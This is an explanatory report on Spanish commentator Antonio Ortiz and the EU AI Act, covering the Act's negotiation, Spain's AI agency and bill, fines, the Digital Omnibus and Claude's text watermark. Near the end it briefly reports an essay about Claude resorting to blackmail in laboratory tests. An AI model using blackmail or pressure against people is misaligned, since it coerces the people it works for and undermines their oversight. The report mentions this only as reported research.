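# Antonio Ortiz on the EU AI Act and AI regulation in Spain

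## Antonio Ortiz and the making of the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

Antonio Ortiz is a Spanish technology analyst who covers artificial intelligence in a newsletter, Error500, and a weekly podcast, Monos Estocásticos. He started the podcast in January 2023, while the European Union was working on the AI Act. The Act sets duties for AI systems according to the risk of their use, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Spain's government played a larger role than most because it chaired the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, when the negotiators reached a deal.

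Ortiz came to AI from publishing. According to *Antonio Ortiz Medina*, a thin online profile on me.sh, he lives in Málaga and created digital media and directed their strategy before becoming an analyst, writer and trainer. El Periódico (2023) described him as a writer and populariser of technology. He therefore comments on European law as an informed generalist and is unlikely to cite specific articles.

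Error500 is free and comes out about twice a week. Its motto, as listed in Reletter's *Error500*, translates roughly as "we don't know much, we muddle through". Ortiz signs the essays and takes positions in them. In one from 2026 he argued that the time to oppose AI glasses that record is now, and he reread his October 2024 analysis to see which parts had lasted. Monos Estocásticos ("stochastic monkeys") is looser. Ortiz and his co-host Matías S. Zavia released the first episode on 15 January 2023 and had reached 190 by early November 2026, according to Pod Engine's *monos estocásticos*. The name plays on "stochastic parrots", a term critics use for language models that string words together by probability without understanding them. The two hosts describe themselves this way in the show's blurb.

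The podcast's jokes make it hard to tell what Ortiz thinks. An episode of October 2026 has a title about Anthropic losing 80 billion dollars while the Murcia peach gives cause for optimism. In April 2026 he opened with the theory that polyamorous households are the best prepared for mass unemployment because they spread their risk over more salaries, which he presumably did not mean as a policy proposal. Attribution is also difficult. The transcript in StationLM's *El poliamor explicado con OpenAI y Microsoft* (2026) mixes Spanish with broken English and does not separate the two speakers. The list of "insights" above it, some of them about European regulation, does not name the speaker for any item. A remark from the podcast may therefore be a joke, or it may be Zavia's. A signed essay or a direct answer to a newspaper's question is much better evidence of Ortiz's views.

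### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act regulates AI systems according to how they are used, so the same face-matching software can be lawful on a phone's lock screen and forbidden on a police camera. Lawyers and officials usually explain the scheme as four levels of risk.

The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them badly for it in an unrelated part of life. The next level down is high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A company may sell one only if it manages the risks, documents how the system works, keeps logs, makes human oversight possible and shows that the system meets the Act's requirements before it reaches the market. Systems at the third level only have to meet transparency rules. A customer-service chatbot, for example, must let people know they are talking to a machine.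 Everything else, such as a spam filter, counts as minimal risk, and the Act adds almost nothing to the laws that already applied.

The annex to the Act classes educational software as high-risk if it decides on admission, evaluates what students have learned, places them at a level or monitors them for cheating in exams. A tool that drafts a teacher's worksheets is not in this category. Many summaries make the category sound broader than it is. *Etica e IA* (Martinez and Casanovas, 2024), for example, describes educational products as high-risk.

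Sorting by use works poorly for a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which has no particular use until somebody builds a product on it. The same model can end up in a spam filter and in a hiring system. This problem caused most of the trouble in the negotiation.

### From the Commission's proposal to the final vote

The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. The member states had nearly finished their own version when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They adopted that version a week later, leaving most of the rules for general-purpose systems to a later act of the Commission.

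The European Parliament had more time to react. On 14 June 2023 it voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that placed binding duties on developers of what it called foundation models. They would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, then began.

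In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules of that kind. They wanted the Act to regulate applications, not the underlying technology. Developers would write a technical description of each model and sign a code of conduct, with no sanctions at first. The three governments feared for the few European companies with a chance of competing, especially Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Fortune (2023) called the counter-proposal "weak sauce" compared with what Parliament wanted, and said the talks would probably slip into 2024. Such a delay would have been dangerous because elections in June would replace the Parliament and then the Commission.

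The three governments had a decent argument from consistency. If risk lies in the use, a law about risk should regulate the use, rather than a model that has not yet been put to any. But a small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model cannot document training data it has never seen, or test for flaws that only the developer has the means to find. Putting all the duties on the application would give them to the party least able to carry them out. The dispute was more about who in the supply chain has the information than about how much to regulate, and on that point Parliament's side had the stronger argument. The objection that its heavier duties were disproportionate for a company of Mistral's size had more force.

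Expansión (2023) reported that the text had stalled over the regulation of the models and the use of biometric cameras. The last session opened on 6 December 2023 under the Spanish presidency and took more than 36 hours, according to Fernández (2023) in *Los negociadores europeos alcanzan el acuerdo definitivo*. apDC's *AI Act, Product Liability Directive, Platform Workers' Rulebook reach political agreement* (2023) reports that the negotiators settled the models, the easier of the two subjects, in the first stretch, together with open source and governance. The talks broke off after 22 hours over a Spanish proposal on law enforcement that had no majority. The negotiators agreed on law enforcement late on Friday 8 December, and the Council announced the agreement the next day, twelve days after Fortune had predicted a delay.

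The compromise on models kept binding law, against the wishes of the French, German and Italian governments. It set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. Part of the three governments' idea survived, because developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

Spanish sources date the Act differently because an EU law passes through several formal steps. Pérez-Llorca's *La primera regulacion de la Inteligencia Artificial ya esta aqui* (2024) dates the EU's adoption to 13 March 2024, the day of Parliament's vote (523 in favour, 46 against, 49 abstentions). Martinez and Casanovas use 21 May, when the Council approved the text and it became final. The regulation is dated 13 June, when it was signed. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with the bans due to apply from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from August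 2025 and most of the rest from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus later changed this calendar for high-risk systems.

### The rules for general-purpose models

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* (2024), every provider of a general-purpose model has the same basic duties:

- It must keep technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested it, ready for the Commission's AI Office.
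- It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. This is the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most capable models and can spread through everything built on them. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, where testers try to make the model misbehave. These providers must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft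 and intrusion.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this group when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, i.e. elementary sums and multiplications. Nobody counts these one by one. Engineers estimate them with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The six comes from how training works. Each token passes forwards through the model, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition). Then a backward pass works out how to correct each parameter, which costs about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs

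6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^25

and lands just over the line. Take away one trillion tokens and the result is 9.6 × 10^24, just under it. No one would expect to notice the difference between the two models in use.

The drafters knew the threshold was crude and allowed for exceptions. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of knowing that it will, but may argue that its model lacks the capabilities that justify the label. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The count is cumulative and includes, for instance, computation used to generate synthetic training data, so applying the rule of thumb to the main training run alone can give too low a figure.

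The case for using computation is that a company can estimate it before training starts and that it is hard to dispute afterwards. But computation measures effort, and as training methods improve, a given level of ability takes fewer operations. Models that stay below 10^25 operations therefore become steadily more capable if the threshold stays the same, which is why the Commission has the power to change it.

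### What Ortiz said in October 2023

There is no known Error500 essay or podcast episode in which Ortiz discusses the foundation-model dispute, the December deal or the final vote. He may still have discussed them, since the podcast came out weekly through most of this period and Pod Engine has transcripts for only 111 of its 190 episodes.

Ortiz did, however, give El Periódico a long interview about the future of the internet, published on 5 October 2023 while the trilogue was under way. The AI Act never comes up. The European laws that he and the interviewer discuss are the ones on interoperability, the ability of rival services to work together. The interview therefore shows how he thought about Brussels as a regulator, but readers can only guess from it what he thought of the Act itself.

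The interviewer began with a 2022 declaration in favour of an open and free internet, backed by the EU, the United States and dozens of other countries. Ortiz thought its signatories actually wanted a more controlled, more regulated and less wild internet. In his view, the utopians of the 1990s, who had hoped for an alternative to capitalism, had lost. Large American corporations had centralised the network, and disenchantment followed. He now saw three internets: a tightly controlled Chinese one, an American one that belonged to the technology giants, and a European one with a greater demand for regulation. If Brussels went on playing the technological sheriff, he thought, Europeans would end up with a different internet.

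Ortiz used the sheriff to describe a role, and nothing in the interview suggests he meant it as a compliment or a complaint. He said he favoured decentralisation but was very pessimistic about it. Large platforms shape what people can say in public and who sees it, and he gave the example of Instagram, whose ban on images of women's breasts limits what artists can post. But the platforms also bring reach, discovery and income, and the decentralised rivals of X were too complicated for most people. He saw no alternative to the big platforms at that point. His explanation of China's wall follows from the same view of media. Newspapers and broadcasting were hard to enter in the twentieth century, so most outlets were moderate. The internet removed that barrier, algorithms then rewarded whatever stirred emotion, and authoritarian governments responded with strict control.

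Ortiz clearly supported one European measure, forcing the tech giants to make their services interoperable. He argued that companies start open and close up as they gain power, as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok had done, and that a newcomer can hardly compete with them without interoperability. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 introduced such a requirement, but it is narrower than the interviewer's example of a WhatsApp message arriving in Telegram might suggest. WhatsApp must open its basic messaging only to rivals that ask, so Telegram would first have to request access.

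Ortiz expected AI to be the technology of the decade and to work like electricity, with most of its value hidden behind products much like the ones people already use. He thought language models would become a platform, as Apple's App Store had, with developers racing to build on them. If he is right, his own argument about closed platforms should apply to the companies that own the models. The AI Act only requires those companies to inform the developers who depend on them. It does not require them to open their models to rivals or make it easy for customers to switch. His forecast also closely describes the dependence that led Parliament to put duties on the model as well as the product. He did not draw that conclusion in the interview, and it should not be attributed to him.

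His remarks on disinformation can be compared more directly with the text. When the interviewer raised the prospect of a web full of AI-generated falsehoods, Ortiz agreed that people would be fooled, but he expected them to grow more sceptical and reputable news brands to benefit. He thought observers were underestimating society's ability to defend itself. He considered fake intimate images a more serious problem, and pointed to Almendralejo, the town in Extremadura where AI-made nude images of local schoolgirls had circulated among their classmates a few weeks earlier.

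The 2024 Act nearly reverses these priorities. It deals with deepfakes mainly through labelling. Providers must mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way, and those who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Labelling helps a voter who might otherwise believe a forged speech, but it does very little for a girl in Almendralejo, because the harm to her does not depend on anyone believing that the picture is real. The duty to disclose would not have applied to the boys who shared the images either, because the Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. The EU dealt with that conduct in a separate directive of May 2024 on violence against women, which requires member states to criminalise spreading such fakes where serious harm is likely. A ban on the "nudification" apps themselves was added to the AI Act only with the Digital Omnibus in 2026. Two months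 before the deal, Ortiz had picked out a harm that the negotiators left largely to other laws. He was also confident that scepticism would take care of the rest, but this was a hunch, and he offered no data for it.

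## Spain's AI agency, its sandbox and the national AI bill, 2022 to 2026

When El Periódico published its interview with Ortiz in October 2023, Spain had already approved the statute of an agency to enforce the AI Act, although negotiators in Brussels had not yet agreed on the Act's text. There is no known comment by Ortiz on that agency, the testing programme that followed or the bill that would let the agency fine companies. His writing touches on Spanish AI policy only when he discusses the marking of machine-written text, a subject he came to through an American company's announcement.

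### An agency ahead of its law

Spain announced its AI agency, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), in its budget law for 2022 and provided for it again in a start-up law in December 2022. That month the government chose A Coruña, in Galicia, as the agency's seat, under a policy of spreading state bodies around the country. The city council gave the agency a building called La Terraza.

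The government approved AESIA's statute on 22 August 2023. BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), the text published in the official gazette, lists supervision, advice and training among the agency's tasks, along with inspection and sanctions where European law provides for them. The health authorities and the labour inspectorate keep their existing powers. Until the European rules applied, AESIA was to use quality seals to supervise companies that volunteered.

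According to the decree's preamble, the government put it on an urgent track in June 2023 to be ready for a requirement in the Commission's proposal that each member state choose a "national supervisory authority". The final Act changed this requirement slightly, so each country needs at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which inspects systems and punishes breaches.

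The government has emphasized how early it acted. La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), a set of slides from the prime minister's office, calls Spain the first European country with an AI supervision agency. The agency's director, Ignasi Belda, went further in a January interview, MAPFRE Global Risks' *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026), saying that Spain was designing AI governance in Europe.

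But an agency can enforce little without a list of offences. According to the preamble of the government's own bill, only a law passed by parliament can define offences, grade the penalties and give a body the power to impose them. AESIA's statute is a royal decree, which the government issues by itself, so it mentions sanctions but gives the agency none to apply. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for member states to have penalties ready, and the Spanish bill had not reached parliament by then.

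### The sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test AI systems against legal requirements with a regulator's help. The government created Spain's sandbox through Royal Decree 817/2023 of 8 November 2023, a month before the deal on the Act, so participants would be testing their systems against a draft law. The ministry in charge of digital policy, not AESIA, ran the sandbox.

Companies and public bodies established in Spain could apply if they supplied or used a high-risk system, a general-purpose system or a foundation model. The selection criteria included innovation, social impact and the maturity of the system, and the ministry also wanted a spread of high-risk uses. The first call came more than a year later, in December 2024, and offered places for up to twelve high-risk systems. The ministry chose twelve in April 2025. Between the call and the selection, the Ministerio para la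 Transformación Digital's press note *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (2025) pointed out that Spain was acting before the European duty to set up a sandbox took effect.

Participants had to make their systems meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI and then assess the result themselves, with guidance from the ministry. A hypothetical firm selling software that ranks job applicants would list ways the ranking could go wrong, such as marking down people with career breaks, and check whether its training data made that likely. It would write the technical documentation, set up logs, design the screen so that a recruiter could understand and overrule a ranking, and plan how to monitor the product once customers were using it.

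The lessons went into sixteen guides, which AESIA published in December 2025. Two are introductions, thirteen cover single topics such as risk management, human oversight or cybersecurity, and the last explains a set of checklists. They are probably the most useful thing the sandbox produced, because companies that never took part can use them too. But they are not binding, and following them does not give a company a presumption of compliance with the Act. Only harmonised European standards carry that presumption.

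Taking part gave companies very little legal protection. They remained liable for any damage their tests caused, and data protection law applied as usual. In the sandboxes that the AI Act requires, authorities may not fine participants for breaching the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Participants must still compensate anyone they harm. This protection probably does not cover the Spanish pilot, because the bill would repeal the 2023 decree to set up a new sandbox that meets the European obligation. This made little practical difference to the twelve systems, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply and the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and later.

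AESIA would run the new sandbox. Only other supervisors could open their own, each within its field. The government argues that companies join a sandbox for legal certainty, so the advice they get there has to match the view of the people who will later inspect them. A ministry ran the pilot before anyone had named the inspectors, so it could not guarantee that match.

### The bill's slow progress

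The cabinet approved a first draft of the national law in March 2025. According to ESMARTCITY (2025), the draft was to go through the urgent procedure, collect the required opinions and return to the cabinet before going to parliament. It returned to the cabinet on 26 May 2026.

By 2026 the bill had grown to include measures to encourage the use of AI in central government, which the ministry presented as new (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026). Every state body would have to appoint an AI delegate, and the state would keep an inventory of the AI systems it uses in administrative procedures. The inventory would leave out large areas, including defence, cybersecurity and social security fraud detection, and it may not show how the tax authority selects people for inspection. The government pairs the bill with spending, and its slides mention both more than €1.5 billion for deploying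 AI and ALIA, a public AI project for the Spanish language.

*Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026) contains the text of the bill. On 8 June 2026 the governing board of Congress sent the bill to the committee on economy, trade and digital transformation, with amendments due by 30 June. That deadline is the last documented step. Congress often extends such deadlines for months, and a vote on the bill by December 2026 is unconfirmed, so the provisions below are best read as proposals. The bill is for an organic law, the type the Spanish constitution requires for matters such as fundamental rights. It needs an absolute majority of 176 of the 350 seats in Congress, which the governing coalition does not have on its own.

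### Who would supervise what

The bill makes AESIA the default authority and gives several fields to others:

- AESIA would cover education, employment, critical infrastructure, most essential services and the transparency duties, as well as bans such as the one on social scoring.
- The data protection agency, AEPD, and its regional counterparts would cover migration and border control and much of biometrics.
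- The General Council of the Judiciary, which governs the courts, would cover AI in policing and justice.
- The Bank of Spain and the securities regulator would cover credit scoring by the firms they already supervise, and the insurance directorate would cover the pricing of life and health insurance.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models directly, so AESIA could act against a Spanish firm's hiring tool but could not punish the developer of the underlying model for breaching the rules on such models.

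The government defends the split on grounds of expertise, and the Act requires part of it. A single bank might deal with AESIA over its recruitment software, the Bank of Spain over its credit scores and AEPD over the personal data in both. Jove Villares (2025), in a legal study based on the first draft, identified the areas where such overlaps were most likely and coordination most necessary. Under the bill, an authority whose decision affects another's field must consult it by requesting a report, which is due within ten working days. AESIA would also chair a joint committee, but the committee's decisions would not bind the judiciary's council or independent authorities such as AEPD, so it could not settle a serious disagreement between AEPD and AESIA.

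The bill is weaker on elections. The 2025 draft made the central electoral board responsible for supervising AI systems that might influence voters, but the 2026 bill gives that role to AESIA. The bill's preamble acknowledges that the Act requires supervisors of AI in policing, borders, justice and democracy to be especially independent, yet AESIA belongs to a ministry, and ministers answer to a party that contests those elections. The bill allows six months to convert AESIA into another type of public body, and how well this safeguards its independence will depend on which type the government chooses.

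### The fines

The bill classes breaches as very serious, serious or minor. The maximum fine for most companies is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, while for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower of the two.

| Breach | Ceiling | Large company, €2 billion turnover | Small firm, €10 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €700,000 |
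| Failing to report a serious incident | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €300,000 |
| Serious breaches, including most high-risk duties and unlabelled AI content | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €100,000 |
| Minor breaches, such as incomplete answers to an authority | €500,000 or 0.5% | €10 million | €50,000 |

For the large company in the top row, 7% of €2 billion is €140 million, which is the maximum fine because it is more than €35 million. For large companies, the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, because 7% of €500 million is €35 million. For the small firm, the lower figure applies, so the maximum is 7% of turnover, or €700,000.

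This makes the maximum fine jump when a firm outgrows the small-firm category. Under the EU definition that the bill adopts, a firm in that category must have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. A firm with 240 employees and a turnover of €50 million would face a maximum fine of €3.5 million. With 260 employees and the same turnover, the maximum would be €35 million, or 70% of a year's sales. A lawyer advising the firm would have to mention that figure, although no sensible authority would go that far and the bill obliges it to weigh the company's size, the harm done and how far the company cooperated.

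Public bodies would not be fined. If a ministry or a city council broke the rules, the supervisor would declare the breach, issue a warning and order corrections. The Act lets each country decide whether to fine public bodies, and there is a case for exempting them, since a fine on a ministry only moves public money around. But public bodies use some of the AI systems with the greatest power over people, such as those that decide on benefits or help the police, and they would risk mostly their reputation if they broke the rules.

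Anyone could complain through a single contact point at AESIA, which would pass the complaint to the right authority within ten working days. Complaining would not make a person a party to the case. The authority would then have eighteen months to decide on a serious or very serious breach and nine months on a minor one. A company that admits a minor breach and fixes it in time would receive only an unpublished warning.

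### Labelling, Dans and Ortiz

The bill's rules on labelling AI content have drawn the most attention, and much of the alarm about them comes from citing the wrong maximum fine. Enrique Dans (2025), who teaches at IE University in Madrid, asked in *Multas millonarias por deepfakes*, a column in the business section of El Español, whether the fines protected democracy or put up a legal barrier to innovation. He put the penalty for failing to label AI content properly at up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. In the 2026 bill, that ceiling applies only to banned practices. Labelling failures carry at most €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, so the maximum for a company with €2 billion in turnover is €20 million instead of €140 million.

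Spain's fines would be lower here than European law allows, since the Act permits up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of the transparency duties. The bill still classes the main breaches as serious because, according to its preamble, they put people at risk and make supervision less effective. Dans's question about innovation applies whatever the size of the fine, because labelling costs money even if nobody is fined. But the text now before Congress does not support an argument that the penalties would be ruinous.

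The doubt about the fines is Dans's, and nothing shows that Ortiz shares it. Ortiz wrote about a related subject in Error500 around August 2026, in an essay called "Claude, chivato", or "Claude, the snitch". In the opening, which is available on Reletter, he lists among the summer's AI stories Anthropic's announcement that new Claude models would put an invisible watermark in the text they write. The EU prompted the change, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* presents the marking as part of the company's commitments under a European code of practice. The word "snitch" suits a mark that can give away whoever pasted the text, but a joke in a title isn't enough to show what Ortiz thinks of the rule.

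A few weeks later, in "La sospecha permanente" ("Permanent suspicion"), Ortiz wrote that he believed he had caught a columnist at one of Spain's big newspapers publishing pieces written largely with Claude. In 2023 he had expected a web full of machine-made falsehoods to send readers back to reputable news brands, and now he suspected one of them. The Spanish fines would probably not apply to such a columnist. The Act requires a label on AI-written text about matters of public interest, except when a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, as newspapers normally do.

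## Whether European rules hold back innovation: the debate of 2025 and 2026

Ortiz's fullest known remarks on the AI Act date from 30 April 2026, when he and Zavia discussed OpenEvidence, an American chatbot for doctors. Its maker had just withdrawn it from Europe and blamed the Act. Ortiz doubted that the Act was the reason. By then the biggest AI companies had spent nine months working under a voluntary European code, and Brussels was about to postpone a large part of the Act that had not yet applied.

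### The code of practice

The code sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. The Commission published the code in July 2025, about three weeks before those duties took effect.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. In Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, while Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Mistral also signed, although it was among the European companies that had just asked for a two-year delay to the Act, which the Commission rejected,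 according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

Kaplan's complaint is weakened by the fact that signing the code is voluntary. But a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, as ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* explains, and officials already have the code to measure it against. Refusing is therefore a disadvantage, though a smaller one than Meta implied. For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone over these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, order changes to a model and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

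No comment by Ortiz on the code or on Meta's refusal is known.

### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the rest of the Act was also due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. According to Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, the Council gave the amendment its final approval on 29 June 2026 and the text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, six days before the 2 August deadline.

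| Rule | Earlier date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products that already need safety approval | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | Same date, with extra time to mark content from systems already on sale |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

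The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment also moves some supervision from national authorities to the European Commission's AI Office, which gains exclusive powers over certain systems, according to ECIJA's *El Parlamento Europeo y el Consejo aprueban el Ómnibus digital sobre IA* (2026). These are mainly products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so national agencies such as Spain's AESIA would have a smaller role in supervising products like ChatGPT.

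Critics attacked the delay from opposite directions. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reported that when the Commission announced it, members of the European Parliament and outside experts regretted a retreat from rules that were barely a year old. By September 2026, critics often complained that the retreat had been too small. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real, since high-risk systems will face much the same demands later. The Good Lobby (2026) suspects that the amendment made the rulebook even more complicated. The last two have a point, because a firm that could not afford to comply in 2026 will probably be no better placed in 2027 unless the promised standards make the work cheaper.

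Ortiz brought up the Omnibus in the April episode, while negotiations were still under way. He admitted that the subject kept ending up at the bottom of the running order and never made it into the show, and he seemed to think listeners had little interest in legal matters. That may explain why he has said so little about the Act. He then described a view that had been gaining support since Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, published his report on European competitiveness in 2024. Its supporters worry less about hypothetical dangers of AI than about Europe missing the key technology of the century. They would limit preventive rules and regulate afterwards if something went wrong, as the Americans do.

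Ortiz introduced this view as a current of opinion rather than as his own, though he did not argue against it. He then said that the Omnibus would also be stricter in places, notably on sexualised images of other people, which he had singled out in 2023 as a more serious problem than disinformation. He did not say in April whether he welcomed the ban or the delay.

### Why OpenEvidence left

OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions for free and is funded by pharmaceutical advertising. In its farewell message, which the hosts put on screen, OpenEvidence cited regulatory uncertainty, particularly the AI Act, and encouraged users to write to their members of the European Parliament. Ortiz found the message quite aggressive. In the StationLM transcript, the man giving the analysis addresses "Mati" partway through, so he is very likely Ortiz.

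Ortiz suspected that privacy law and drug advertising law explained the company's departure better than the AI Act did. The Act's toughest measures had not yet taken effect, so the company was at most leaving as a precaution. Privacy law protects health data strictly. Doctors do not type patients' names into the chatbot, but Ortiz pointed out that the surrounding data can still identify a patient. If the company knows which hospital and department a question about a rare disease came from, and at what time, the question may point to one person. Europe also heavily regulates drug advertising, on which the company's income depends.

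Ortiz had no inside knowledge and did not claim any, but the timing supports his view. If regulators had treated the chatbot as a medical device, its high-risk duties under the Act would have started in August 2027 at the earliest, sixteen months after it left. OpenEvidence also announced in its farewell message that it was leaving the United Kingdom, where the AI Act does not apply. This is even stronger evidence, though Ortiz does not seem to have noticed it. Britain does have its own version of the EU's privacy law, strict rules on advertising medicines and a regime for medical devices. Since OpenEvidence left both places at once, it was probably reacting to something they have in common.

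The Act may still have played a part, since investors and lawyers look ahead, and a company may decide that a market with another law on the way is no longer worth the trouble. The case shows that European rules taken together can deprive doctors of a tool that some of them liked (Ortiz mentioned doctors who had recommended it to him), but it is poor evidence about the AI Act alone. StationLM's automatic summary of the episode lists the Act among the rules that drive companies out of Europe, which is nearly the opposite of Ortiz's view.

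### Google's assistant and the competition rules

Just before the OpenEvidence story, apparently the same speaker (no change of speaker is visible) gave an example of European law helping newcomers. The EU had warned Google about Gemini, its AI assistant on Android phones. Under the Digital Markets Act, Google must offer rival assistants the same access to the phone's hardware and contents that Gemini has, if the user agrees. ChatGPT or Claude could then read a message and act on it as Gemini can. He thought Europeans might end up better off than Americans, because a US court would settle the question in ten years' time, too late for a rival to become the assistant people use on their phones.

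This fits his support for interoperability in the October 2023 interview, but it is a forecast, and he had no finished product as evidence. Google could instead keep a feature out of Europe to avoid sharing it. Apple did something similar in 2024, when it held back iPhone Mirroring, which shows the phone's screen on a Mac, citing the Digital Markets Act. In either case, the relevant law is competition law. The AI Act does not require companies to open their phones to rival assistants.

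The companies that would benefit first are mostly American, so the rule would do more for choice than for European independence. Ortiz has come closer to the subject of dependence when writing about culture. *Claude es chantajista porque el mundo le hizo así*, an essay in Error500, discusses why Claude had resorted to blackmail in laboratory tests. In it, he feared that models trained on the same high-quality texts would converge on one view of the world, socially progressive and somewhat left of centre, and that cultural plurality would shrink as people used them for creative work. He blamed the training texts and the safety filtering, and did not propose a law. He was grateful to Anthropic for publishing worrying findings about its own model.

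Ortiz has made no known statement on the shortage of European capital and computing power, the other common explanation for Europe's lag, but that shortage matters for judging the Act. Fortune (2026) stresses that Draghi gave several reasons for Europe's weakness, beginning with a widening gap in innovation. One of the best-known figures in Draghi's report is that 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 reached a value of a billion dollars, and that 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The Commission only proposed the AI Act in 2021, so something else drove those companies away.

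### The watermark in Claude's text

The Act clearly changed Anthropic's Claude. Under the Act's marking duty, and a code of practice separate from the one Meta rejected, Anthropic marks the output of Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the company does this wherever it offers Claude, including outside the EU, with a pattern in the wording of text and a digital signature in generated media files. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg links the change to new rules in both California and Europe, but the Californian law covers only images, audio and video, so the text mark is a result of the European rules.

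A picture file has room for a hidden signature, but plain text has only its words. One published method, which may not be the one Anthropic uses, works on the choice of words. A language model writes by picking each token from a list of candidates. Before each pick, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and it makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing. Anyone with the key can redo the splits and count. In 200 tokens of ordinary human text about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of

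√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7

If 140 are green, the text is more than five standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million texts. But a 20-token passage with the same share has 14 green tokens, and chance produces at least that many in about one in 17 such passages, too often to justify an accusation. Thorough rewriting also removes the signal because it replaces the tokens.

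Another problem, raised by Axios, is that a press officer who writes a release herself and asks Claude to tidy or translate it may get back a text with an AI mark. The Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, so marking a lightly corrected draft goes further than the law requires. Marking everything is presumably easier than judging each request. The mark is evidence that Claude processed the text, but it cannot show who had the ideas.

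That limit matters for Ortiz's joke about Claude as a snitch, because Claude can report the wrong person. Ortiz does not mention the Act in the opening of his essay on Reletter.

### Glasses that record

His essay against recording glasses is the closest his known work of 2026 comes to a call for restraint. In October 2024 he had predicted that connected glasses might arrive gradually and then all at once. The title of the 2026 essay leaves open whether the response should be a ban, social disapproval or restraint by the manufacturers.

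That summer, Fortune (2026) described a public backlash against Meta's glasses and reported that Meta's Instagram had disabled several accounts that gained millions of followers with live video from the glasses. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, Meta was also tightening its safeguard against covert recording while reportedly testing a "super-sensing" prototype. It is doubtful that a company working on both will protect the people its glasses record.

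European law already covers some of this, though mostly outside the AI Act. The Act does not forbid a private person to film a stranger on the street and ask an assistant what the camera sees. Privacy law is more likely to apply. It exempts purely personal activities, but in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a man whose home security camera also covered the public footpath could not rely on that exemption. Someone who films passers-by through a pair of glasses might not be able to rely on it either. The law is hard to enforce, however, because the passer-by has to notice the camera first. If Ortiz wants new law, he could reasonably argue that the existing rules protect people badly here, which would be an argument for more regulation.

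### The argument among Spanish writers

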